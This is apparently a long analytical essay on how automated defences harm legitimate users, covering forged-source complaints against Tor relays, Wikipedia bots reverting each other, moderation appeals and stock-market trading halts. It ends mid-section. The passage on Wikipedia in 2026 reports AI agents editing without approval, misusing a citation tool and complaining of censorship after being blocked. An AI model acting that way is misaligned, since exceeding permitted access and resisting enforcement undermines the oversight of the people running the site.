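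Pierre Bourdon, who writes as delroth (2024), received one of these complaints through his hosting company, Hetzner. It listed 25 blocked connection attempts over about 70 minutes, all to a port that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. He spent an hour or two searching his server for signs of a break-in and found none. He then noticed that computers he had never contacted were sending him replies refusing a connection. Two other relays he ran, in different countries and with different providers, were receiving the same kind of reply. Somebody else had sent the requests and forged his servers' addresses as the source, so the replies went to his servers.

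Other complaints rested on even less evidence. Proulx (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, described one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that cited three packets, the small units in which computers send data. An operator replying to gus (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, had received a complaint that cited nine attempts in two days. Morgan (2024), in the same mailing-list discussion, mentioned a complaint about an attack on a private network address, which should have been enough to discredit the log because nobody can reach such an address over the internet.

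The Tor Project says only a few relays went offline, temporarily, and users were unaffected. But one operator, called Marie, lost ten servers at the hosting company IONOS, and only two had come back by early November. She thought other factors may have contributed, because having about 13 of the company's cheapest servers, at one euro a month each, could have looked like abuse. Another operator said a host had shut down a relay without sending any message. If a host considers only its own losses, it has little reason to investigate before closing a server that brings in one euro a month.

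*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's statement, says that the complaints began on 20 October and that investigators found and shut down the source on 7 November. They had help from the Tor community, the digital security group InterSecLab, and Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet. The Tor Project did not say publicly who was behind the attack or how the investigators traced it. Bourdon had pointed out that the victim of a forged address cannot trace the forged traffic without help from the networks that carried it.

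Some forged traffic may have continued. In comments on *Defending the Tor network*, an operator reported that a relay started after the shutdown was still receiving replies to requests it had not sent, while machines that had never run a relay received none. According to a message in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), the company that sent many of the complaints later wrote that the experience had made it think about a quick way to identify forged addresses.

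### Defences against planted evidence

A defender can start by requiring evidence that an outsider cannot easily forge. To open an ordinary internet connection, one computer sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms the reply. If the request has a forged address, the reply goes to the real owner of that address, so the forger normally cannot complete the exchange. A blocked request therefore proves only that someone put that address on it. If an attacker completes a connection and then tries passwords, the traffic almost certainly came through the logged address. Software that sends complaints or adds addresses to blocklists should wait for such evidence.

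An attacker flooding a server with requests doesn't need the replies, so it can forge the sender's address. The defender can't wait for a completed connection before responding, but it can limit the traffic briefly and avoid reporting the apparent sender. Even a completed connection doesn't prove that the address's owner is guilty, because an intruder may have taken over the machine or many customers may share the address.

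Email already has a similar safeguard. Herr and Levine write that a message that fails DMARC should not affect the reputation of the domain in its From line. If spammers forge the bakery's address, a provider that follows this advice will not count the spam against the bakery. Signed web requests apply the same principle to programs that visit websites.

For files, the equivalent is to examine the file itself. ESET argued in 2010 that "the cure is validation", and in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kaspersky and ESET researchers warned against using VirusTotal as a substitute for it. A company cannot examine every file by hand, but it can reserve this work for files whose loss would do a lot of damage or for which its only evidence is another company's verdict.

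Defenders also need to record where each verdict came from. A reputation database run by CESNET, the Czech academic network, shows which blocklists contain an address and when each one listed it. If one list adds an address and nine others follow within hours without any new attack, a defender should suspect copying and count the ten listings as one. Listing times alone cannot prove copying, since a real attacker may also hit ten networks in the same hour. It would be better if each list's operators said whether they had observed the attack themselves. Operators who recorded the source of a copied entry could also remove it when the source withdrew it.

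Lists of known harmless items provide a check that doesn't depend on other defenders' verdicts. Before releasing an update, antivirus companies scan a collection of important clean files and withdraw any rule that flags one. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's product also checks a database of approved files each time it detects something. In Microsoft's printer case, listing an exact fingerprint of the original file could have protected that file while leaving the altered copy blocked.

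These lists of clean files are never complete. The head of Dr.Web said that his company could not "gather all the clean files in the world". Small firms' software is the most likely to be missing. Independent tests can give companies a reason to keep looking for missing files. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) runs antivirus products on clean files and publishes their false alarms, so a product that flags every file other products flag would do badly.

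When all of this fails, the victim needs a way to appeal. *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by the volunteer digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, says that hosting companies usually take a server down after a few complaints, mostly without any appeal. The Tor Project gave its operators a template for replying to their hosts. An appeal works best if the host asks for an explanation before it acts, at least when the evidence is a few blocked requests and waiting would do little harm. If the appeal succeeds, the host should also tell any blocklist that used its verdict.

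Relay operators knew that their servers had gone offline, but a bakery doesn't know that its invoice has been quarantined, so it has no reason to appeal. An email provider therefore has to look for such mistakes itself, for example by checking a random sample of quarantined messages.

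## Moderation bots that undo legitimate work

Wikipedia keeps a public history of its articles that shows which account made each edit. Some accounts belong to bots, programs that edit without a person approving each change. Many bots repair links or tidy references, and a few remove vandalism. An editor who undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of a page is said to revert it. Researchers can use the public history to count how often one bot reverted another. Two studies did this in 2017 and came to very different conclusions.

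### Ten years of reverts

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and used reverts to measure disagreement. Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 24 reverts of other bots on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

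Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in both directions. These reverts were typically about a month apart, and some pairs continued for years. The share of such pairs did not fall over the decade, which suggested that bot owners were not getting better at noticing clashes. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meant bots can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

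The 105 reverts look less alarming given how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. They also found that most of the clashes involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Those links moved to a separate database in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

### What the bots were doing

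In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) explains that this was approved maintenance. A count of reverts alone would make this look like a huge attack on other bots' work.

Wikipedia articles used to contain lists of links to the same article in other languages, which bots kept up to date for years. When the links moved to Wikidata, a shared database, these lists became redundant. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, asked for permission to have his bot remove them after checking that Wikidata already covered the article. English Wikipedia's reviewers approved the task within two days, and he also got approval from other language editions. Addbot deleted legitimate work by the older bots, but readers lost nothing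 because Wikidata now supplied the links.

Addbot's clean-up came too late to be in Tsvetkova's data, but Geiger and Halfaker suspected that much of that data recorded similar work. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots on seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 on articles. On articles, half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit, and the other bot never responded to 93.9% of them, neither of which suggests much conflict.

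To find out what the reverts were for, the researchers closely read individual cases, the bots' approval requests, and any discussion between the bots' operators. They then wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the remaining reverts by edit summary, the short description that operators have their bots attach to each edit. They checked random samples of each type against the actual changes, corrected the patterns, and repeated this until few reverts were left unsorted.

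Two housekeeping tasks, maintaining language links and repairing redirects, made up 95.8% of the reverts on articles. Redirects are pages that send readers from an alternative title to the main article. In February 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, so DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as a revert because the page returned to its earlier text, but both bots were running the same code, and each had correctly followed a human decision.

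Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts on articles were real conflicts. Their narrower estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. It counted only reverts that they had identified as fights or could not explain as routine, that came within 180 days, and that involved two bots with more than one revert between them on the same page.

They make a convincing case that most reverts were routine, because they looked at what the bots had changed. The 0.5% is less useful as an estimate of harm. If a faulty bot deletes a good reference and no other bot puts it back, there is at most one revert, and the narrower estimate leaves it out. Edit summaries can also be wrong. CyberBot II kept describing its edits as rescuing sources while a bug was making it delete them. Checking samples would reveal a common fault of this kind but could miss a rare one. Both researchers were long-standing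 Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. This helped them interpret the edits but may have made them more sympathetic to the bots.

One program undoing another's work is not necessarily friendly fire. An investigator has to establish whether the work was still useful, whether the second program was meant to protect something, and whether anyone lost anything. A count of reversals would treat even routine, planned ones as disputes. On Wikipedia, for example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. In a company, one program might block an address and another might lift the block an hour later as planned.

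In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four busy bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no fights between bots. They did find that RonBot had been listing American footballers as having no declared position when their articles gave one. Another bot, AnomieBOT, often repaired references in text that a person had just added. Of its article edits that people reverted, 93% were removed together with a human's edit. The person reverting usually wanted to remove the other human's text and undid the bot's repair incidentally.

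### Approval before a bot may edit

English Wikipedia tries to prevent clashes by reviewing bots before they run. Its bot policy requires operators to publish a request stating exactly what the bot will do. Other editors can comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually authorises a short trial. The operator supervises the trial, checks the edits and repairs any damage. Approval covers only the requested task, and a completely new task usually needs another request.

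The public request for approval gives the owner of an existing bot a chance to object before a new bot interferes with it. Other safeguards make conflicts easier to notice and stop. Each bot has its own account, must explain its edits, and normally makes no more than twenty edits a minute. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approval.

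Editors can also keep bots away from a page by adding a notice that some bots are programmed to obey, or by posting an "in use" notice while they rewrite it. A bot may ignore the "in use" notice if the page has not been edited for two hours, so a forgotten notice does not block bots permanently.

Approved bots still clashed at times. RussBot and Cydebot both moved articles between categories. In 2009 an administrator told Cydebot to use a new category name but forgot to update the page from which RussBot took its instructions. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot soon moved them again. Each bot was doing its approved task, so reviewing either one alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Bots that depend on the same decision, such as what to name a category, should read it from the same place.

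In 2026 editors had to apply these rules to AI agents. They blocked one, TomWikiAssist, for running without approval after it had written several articles and edited others. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent called the block fair but complained that its edits had been accurate. Even if they were, the block was not friendly fire, because the agent had no permission and so was not a friend in the sense used here. The editors had also deliberately enforced a rule that applies to good and bad edits alike.

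That rule makes sense if editors cannot check everything an agent writes. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed stricter limits on AI-written text, told Reporters' Lab that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that OpenAI agents had also tried to edit pages without disclosure or approval. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. An unapproved agent's first few edits may not show whether it is harmless.

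### ClueBot NG and new editors

Wikipedia's bot policy forbids most unsupervised edits that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because a bot would make too many mistakes. It makes an exception for removing vandalism if the community accepts the false-positive rate. ClueBot NG operates under this exception. It uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to score how much each new edit resembles vandalism, and reverts edits that score above a threshold.

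ClueBot NG's operators first choose what share of good edits they are willing to lose. They can then run the bot's neural network on edits that people have already labelled and set the threshold so that only that share of the good edits score above it. How much vandalism the bot catches depends on how well the network separates vandalism from good edits. In a 2010 discussion of the bot's trial, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, one of its developers put the accepted rate at 0.25%. He wrote that people generally considered this loss acceptable in exchange for eliminating over half of all vandalism.

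Limiting the share of good edits that a bot may revert is simpler than weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, but the share of its reverts that are wrong still depends on how common vandalism is. If a bot catches half of all vandalism and reverts 0.25% of good edits, about 9% of its reverts are wrong when 5% of edits are vandalism, and a third are wrong when only 1% are. The operators would have kept to the same limit in both cases. A community that cares about the people whose work the bot removes should also agree on a limit for the share of reverts that are wrong.

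Most of the mistakes probably affect newcomers. The developer said most false positives were poor edits that resembled vandalism in some way, and people who do not yet know Wikipedia's conventions are more likely to make such edits. Another editor in the same discussion complained that users felt at the mercy of a machine and found it hard to appeal.

ClueBot NG also warns users when it reverts their edits. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, describes a user whom the bot reported to an administrator for blocking after a third act of vandalism. Leaving the block to a person is a sensible safeguard, but an administrator who looks only at the number of warnings could block a well-meaning beginner whose edits were reverted three times for the same clumsy formatting.

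It is harder to establish whether such mistakes drive people away. Geiger and Halfaker note that earlier researchers had raised concerns about bots reverting newcomers' first contributions, and that some newcomers could not tell whether they were dealing with a bot or a person. Neither of the 2017 studies measured the effect. Tsvetkova and colleagues classed anyone whose every edit had been reverted as a vandal, and they acknowledge that this included discouraged newcomers who had left. This mattered little in a study of bots, but in a study of ClueBot NG's accuracy, the same definition would count some of its worst mistakes as successes.

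Researchers could measure the effect of wrongful reverts by comparing newcomers whose good edits scored just above the bot's threshold for reverting with those whose good edits scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that the bot reverted the first group's edits. If fewer newcomers in the first group were still editing a few months later, the reverts would be the likely reason.

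### Removals on large platforms

Anyone can restore an edit that ClueBot NG has wrongly removed, because the old version stays in the page's history. On a social media platform, other users normally cannot see a removed post, and only the platform can bring it back. Platforms also use software to find banned material. Some programs compare each upload with digital fingerprints of known files, and others check whether a new post resembles banned ones.

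Neither method handles context well. A video of an execution is propaganda when the killers post it but may be evidence when a human-rights group does. A fingerprint cannot distinguish the two because the pictures are the same. In 2017 YouTube's new software for finding extremist material removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria, including footage that activists had collected to document atrocities. YouTube restored some of them after complaints, but a witness who has died or gone into hiding cannot complain, and an investigator may never learn that the video existed.

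Moderation bots can also remove posts that argue against extremism. A teacher who quotes a slogan to rebut it uses the same words as someone promoting it, much as a security analyst's question to an AI model can resemble an attacker's. Stricter filtering would remove more extremist posts, but also more of the replies to them.

Copyright enforcement can involve two automated systems, one that sends notices for a rights holder and one that acts on them for the platform. Under US law, platforms risk liability for material they don't remove promptly after a notice. If a broadcaster registers a digital fingerprint of a news programme that contains footage anyone may use, the software may later match the original footage to that fingerprint and wrongly report it as a copy. In August 2012, YouTube briefly removed NASA's own video of a Mars landing after a claim by the news company Scripps.

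Some of these removals are accepted harm, since a platform that uses video fingerprints knows they will sometimes match a news report. They are friendly fire when the platform had not considered that a rule against terrorist videos would also delete evidence against terrorists. In either case, it helps to have a person review matches from known news and human-rights accounts before removal, if the delay would do little harm. A small local group that the platform doesn't recognize would still have to appeal.

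### What successful appeals reveal

The best recent figures on appeals come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge platforms' decisions. In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA appeals do they work*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, puts the success rate at about four in ten.

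Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and decided 52% of the resolved ones against the platform. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025. But according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, this includes cases the user won because the platform never sent the content. We can learn more from those cases about the platform's cooperation than about its moderation.

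These percentages don't measure how often automated removal is wrong, because they mix decisions by people with decisions by software. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also covers some disputes about posts that a platform left up, which a user can win because the platform removed too little. People are also more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong, so the share of appeals that succeed is higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong.

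There are far fewer successful appeals than mistakes. Suppose that a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the rest, the platform receives 19,000 appeals. If its reviewers grant 80% of the appeals against wrongful removals and reject all the others, they restore 8,000 posts.

About 42% of the appeals then succeed, close to the rate in the blog post, but the platform has corrected only 8% of its mistakes. If it counted every decision it had not reversed as correct, it would report an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 10%.

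People have many reasons not to appeal. They may not notice that a platform has quietly reduced a post's audience, or they may decide an old joke is not worth the trouble. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over removed content and suspended accounts only within six months. Appealing can also lead to suspension. According to *DSA appeals do they work*, the platforms' reports show that they suspended far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports about others' posts. Platforms need some protection from people who abuse the system, but the suspensions may deter innocent users who hear about them.

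The DSA also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. Platforms now report in a common format, which makes it easier to compare how many decisions they take on each subject (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity content moderation practices*). Error rates are still not comparable if one platform counts successful appeals and another has people recheck a random sample. The random sample is much better evidence because it includes posts whose authors never appealed. Platforms should also report mistakes separately for groups such as journalists and human-rights organisations, because mistakes affecting them would hardly change the overall average.

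### When two bots keep undoing each other

When a moderation bot wrongly removes a post, the post usually stays removed until somebody acts. If a second program automatically restores it, the two programs can get stuck in a loop, repeatedly removing and restoring the post. This happens when each program's action triggers the other and neither accounts for what has already happened.

In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II repeatedly reverted each other on Wikipedia, although their developers agreed about what the articles should contain. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT detected the broken reference and restored it. The restored reference still had a dead link, so CyberBot II tried to fix it and broke it again. This produced 41 reverts in four days on the article about the Central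 African Republic's foreign relations. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times.

A similar loop between security programs could do more damage. For example, a company's security software might wrongly delete a program file from a server, and a maintenance tool that restores missing files would put it back. The security software would delete the new copy, and the tool would restore it again. If the security software treats a file that keeps coming back as a sign of stubborn malware, it may isolate the server, and the company would lose the use of the whole machine because of a mistake about one file.

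Labelling automatic actions makes such a loop easier to recognise. Each label should name the program that acted, the rule it followed and any earlier action it reversed. The security software could then detect that the company's own tool had restored the file. But CyberBot II's summaries described its intended actions rather than its actual ones, so a program should not treat a label as proof that an action was right. An attacker may also copy a label that is easy to forge.

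Programs also need a limit on how often the same two can reverse each other over the same item. Wikipedia's usual limit of twenty edits a minute did not help, because 41 reverts in four days is only about one every two hours. Geiger and Halfaker's figures suggest that a limit on repeats would rarely interfere with useful work. Only 1.48% of the reverts on articles involved two bots that had reverted each other more than twice on the same page, so stopping them after the second revert would have left more than 98% of reverts alone.

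The programs have to count reverts over a long enough period. From April 2010 to October 2012, FrescoBot shortened certain links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. They made 41 reverts before anybody noticed. Because the reverts were so spread out, a counter that reset each day would never have reached three.

A repeat limit could help an attacker, who might reinstall malware until the defender stopped removing it. As with a cap on severe actions, a defender that reaches the limit should switch to a milder response and alert a person. In the server example, it could block the disputed file from running but keep the machine online, if the server can work without that file. On Wikipedia, the bots can simply stop, since leaving either version in place for a day does little harm.

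The person who takes over should receive the history from both programs and be able to pause both. Human intervention can resolve a bug quickly. After several Wikipedians reported CyberBot II, its developer switched it off, fixed the fault and restarted it. Resolving a conflict takes longer when the operators want different things. Mathbot maintained lists with links that other bots kept changing to comply with Wikipedia's guidelines, but its developer thought the original links were useful. The editors debated for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

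## Trading halts and orders from allied algorithms

Wikipedia's editors could debate two bots' conflicting edits for two months because a wrong link does little harm. On a stock exchange, a burst of automated selling can crash a stock's price within minutes, so exchanges use software that halts trading without waiting for a person. A halt stops everyone from trading, including those who would have brought the price back up. Exchanges also cancel individual orders that would make a firm trade with itself, which requires knowing which orders belong to the same owner.

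### US trading halts in 2026

The United States has two main kinds of automatic trading halt. One, the market-wide circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls too far below its previous close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes unless that fall comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. According to IEX, a US exchange, the industry adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and they were triggered only once before 2020.

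The other kind, the limit up-limit down (LULD) rule, covers individual securities. Exchanges introduced it in 2013 in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The rule sets a band around a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds priced above $3, the band extends 5% in each direction, or 10% in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. For most other securities above $3, it extends 10%.

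The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25.00. Its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and nobody may trade outside it. If heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75, the share enters a limit state. Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes on every exchange.

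The main exchange then holds an auction to find the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose investors want to sell 4,000 shares at any price, and buyers bid for 1,000 at $24.60, 2,000 at $24.40 and 3,000 at $24.20. At $24.40 there are buyers for only 3,000 shares, so the share reopens at $24.20. That becomes the new reference price, and the band now runs from $22.99 to $25.41. The pause helped by giving buyers time to notice that the share was cheap at $23.75. If the orders do not balance within a permitted price range, the exchange extends the pause and widens the range.

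The limit state is a mild response that comes before a severe one, the trading pause, and is usually enough to make the pause unnecessary. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, which is about 43 pauses a day across the whole market.

Exchanges planned an even milder rule for overnight trading, which was due to begin on 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, sets price bands of 20% with no automatic pause. If a share closes at $25 and last trades at $24 in the evening, its overnight band runs from $19.20 (20% below $24) to $30.00 (20% above $25). The main exchange can still halt the share, but the halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session.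 This avoids reopening the share when few people are trading, but makes a mistaken halt much longer.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The LULD rule had its first big test on 24 August 2015, when sharp falls abroad led to a surge of sell orders as US markets opened. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% by 9:35 but back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The SEC counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities that day. A typical day had 39, according to Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

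Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,061 of these halts. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Their prices depend on market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell. If a fund's basket is worth $100 and panicked investors are selling the fund at $80, a market maker can buy the fund and sell the basket, earning $20 and pushing the fund's price back up. But if trading in part of the basket has stopped, the market maker cannot tell whether the basket is still worth $100. It also cannot sell those shares to protect itself against a further fall. It will therefore bid less for the fund or stop bidding.

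Other protections discouraged market makers. Wilson and colleagues think some firms' trading software probably misclassified the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down. Some firms reached automatic risk limits and could not buy more until a person overrode the limits. Restrictions on selling borrowed shares, which market makers often do to hedge, took effect for more than 2,000 securities.

Market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel trades at extreme prices. A firm might buy shares of a fund at $96.00 and sell them at $96.10, then learn that the exchange had cancelled only the purchase. If the price had meanwhile reached $103, replacing the shares would turn a gain of 10 cents per share into a loss of $6.90. Exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, but the fear made firms cautious.

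The LULD rule also stopped prices from recovering. Until 9:45 a.m., the bands were twice their normal width, so a large fund could fall 10% before reaching its limit. The limit then narrowed to 5%. A fund that had dropped from $100 to an average of $90 could rise only to $94.50 before it risked another pause. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlights the finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Wilson and colleagues report that 88% of these upward halts came after the bands narrowed.

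It is less clear how much of the original fall was due to halts. Only 217 of the halts were in company shares, and only 58 of those were in actively traded ones. Late openings affected many more shares. The NYSE opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:40 it had opened only 54% of its securities. Investors could still trade the others elsewhere, but the delay may have made them harder to price. Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because QQQ, a fund whose holdings all opened on time on Nasdaq, also traded well below the value of those holdings until 9:37.

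The NYSE had reason to play down its late openings, and the market makers interviewed for its report had reason to blame the rules instead of their own decision to stop buying. The evidence that the LULD rule delayed the recovery is stronger because it comes from records of when each halt happened.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger only because the index was out of date. The index still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not yet opened, so it showed a 5.2% fall when SPY's holdings were down about 8%. With live prices, the breaker would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes. The error may have been lucky, since SPY began to recover within minutes.

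### Changes after August 2015

The exchanges first changed how they set the reference price. When a security had no opening trade, they had used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. If the only bid for a fund worth $30 was $10 and the only offer was $34, the reference price would be $22, and $30 would fall outside the band. In April 2016, the SEC approved using the previous day's closing price instead (SEC, 2016). The SEC (2019) reported that pauses then dropped significantly.

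The next problem was restarting trading after a halt. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, complained that exchanges did not coordinate their rules for this. Other exchanges could resume after ten minutes even if the main exchange had not found a price, which made another halt more likely. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) extended each pause until the main exchange reopened the security, unless a technical fault prevented it. It also barred trading from restarting without price bands. On 24 August, 4,059 trades had taken place outside the bands, many in the milliseconds before new bands arrived.

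In 2019 the SEC made the LULD rule permanent and approved an end to the double-width bands at the opening. Ending them let a price recover as far as it had fallen without reaching a narrower limit, but it also meant that more securities would reach a limit in the first 15 minutes, when prices normally move most.

The SEC cited research by its own economists that found the LULD rule had reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the single-share breakers it replaced. But the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the 2017 changes, and there had been no other day like 24 August to test them. In 2025 about 1,300 of the more heavily traded funds together averaged fewer than one pause a day. This is reassuring about ordinary trading but gives little indication of how the rule would work in another panic.

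### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from its previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. A move of 7% would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within minutes the index was down 7%. On 7 January it reached both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, so investors could trade for only about 15 minutes. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening. It said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had a "magnet effect".

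The magnet effect is the tendency of a price to move faster towards a threshold because traders expect a halt there. An investor who might need cash in the afternoon has a reason to sell before trading halts, even if the price seems too low. Other investors reason the same way, and their selling brings the halt closer.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a paper by the economist Hui Chen and his co-authors, models this mathematically by comparing the same simulated market with and without a breaker. According to MIT Sloan, the breaker generally lowered share prices. Prices also became more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. A model can show that a magnet effect is possible, but not how strong it is in a real market.

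In the Chinese case, the index fell quickly after each reopening, which looks like good evidence for the effect. But investors also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index might have fallen 7% without a breaker, though probably not so fast.

Events in August 2015 provide some indirect support. Wilson and colleagues report that market makers held back from buying, partly because they feared a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought. Holding back in this way pushes prices towards the threshold, as rushing to sell does.

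In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, US markets triggered their market-wide circuit breakers on four days. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) studied the trades and quotes around these halts. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, whereas under a magnet effect they would have traded more aggressively. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

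WFE's members run circuit breakers, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The test was also limited, because three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening, one of them almost immediately, which left little time for a rush to sell. Nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without a breaker. Chen questioned whether the market needed to be paused so often when the bad news was real.

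A later overnight sell-off is also weak evidence against a strong magnet effect. Futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, fell to their 7% limit and then rebounded, according to NBC Miami. Similarly, about 89% of limit states in single securities in 2025 ended without a pause, so traders do not usually keep selling once a price reaches its band.

The thresholds may explain much of the difference between China and the United States, because a magnet effect should be strongest when the next halt is close and long. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first, at 13%, and triggers only another 15-minute break. None of the four US falls in March 2020 reached it.

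### Friendly fire without mistaken identity

A trading halt can be friendly fire even though it applies to everyone by design and misidentifies nobody, because friendly fire does not require mistaken identity. In the hosting case, the administrator knew exactly where the attack came from and still cut off the company's own email.

The LULD rule treats a large, fast price move as a likely error or a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. That assumption is wrong when a fund's price jumps back towards the value of its holdings, and the pause then stops the traders who are correcting the price. Exchanges depend on these traders, and some are formal allies. The NYSE assigns each of its listed shares a market maker with a duty to help keep trading orderly.

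Exchanges still accept much of the harm from halts in order to prevent trades at absurd prices. They know that a pause will delay some investors who urgently need to sell, and that some pauses will interrupt a fall caused by genuine bad news.

The halts that interrupted funds' price recoveries on 24 August were friendly fire, unless the designers foresaw that narrowing the bands at 9:45 would do this. The same applies where protections designed separately by different organisations kept market makers from hedging. The halts caused by bad reference prices are a mixed case, because exchanges were already working on that problem before August. The NYSE described the effect of the double-width bands in January 2016, so any recoveries they interrupted after that were a known drawback. The SEC did not approve removing the bands until April 2019.

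China's stock market circuit breaker was supposed to calm the market, so it was friendly fire to the extent that it made prices fall faster. Closing the market after a 7% fall was accepted harm, because the regulator had written the closure into the rule.

### Orders that would trade with their owner's

Self-match prevention is much more selective than a halt. A large firm may run many trading algorithms, and one may try to sell a share while another tries to buy it. If their orders matched, the firm would pay fees to trade with itself, and the trade would make the share look more popular than it was. Doing this deliberately is a form of market manipulation called wash trading. To prevent these trades, the firm attaches a shared identifier to both algorithms' orders. When two orders with the same identifier are about to match, the exchange cancels one or both.

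In most systems the firm chooses in advance which order to cancel. Suppose its first algorithm is offering 500 shares at $25.00, and an unrelated seller is next in the queue with 300 shares at the same price. The firm's second algorithm then sends an order to buy 800 shares at $25.00.

| Firm's choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancel the newer order | The purchase disappears, and both offers to sell remain |
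| Cancel the older order | The firm's offer disappears, and it buys 300 shares from the other seller and keeps bidding for 500 |
| Cancel both | Only the other seller's offer remains |
| Reduce the larger order by the smaller | The firm's offer disappears, its purchase shrinks to 300 shares, and it buys them from the other seller |

Cancelling the newer order is simple, but here it also prevents a legitimate purchase from the unrelated seller. Cancelling the older order allows that purchase, but the first algorithm loses its place in the queue. If that algorithm was selling to hedge another position, the firm may be exposed until the algorithm sends a new order. Reducing the larger order allows the same purchase, but the first algorithm still loses its sale and the second stops bidding for the other 500 shares.

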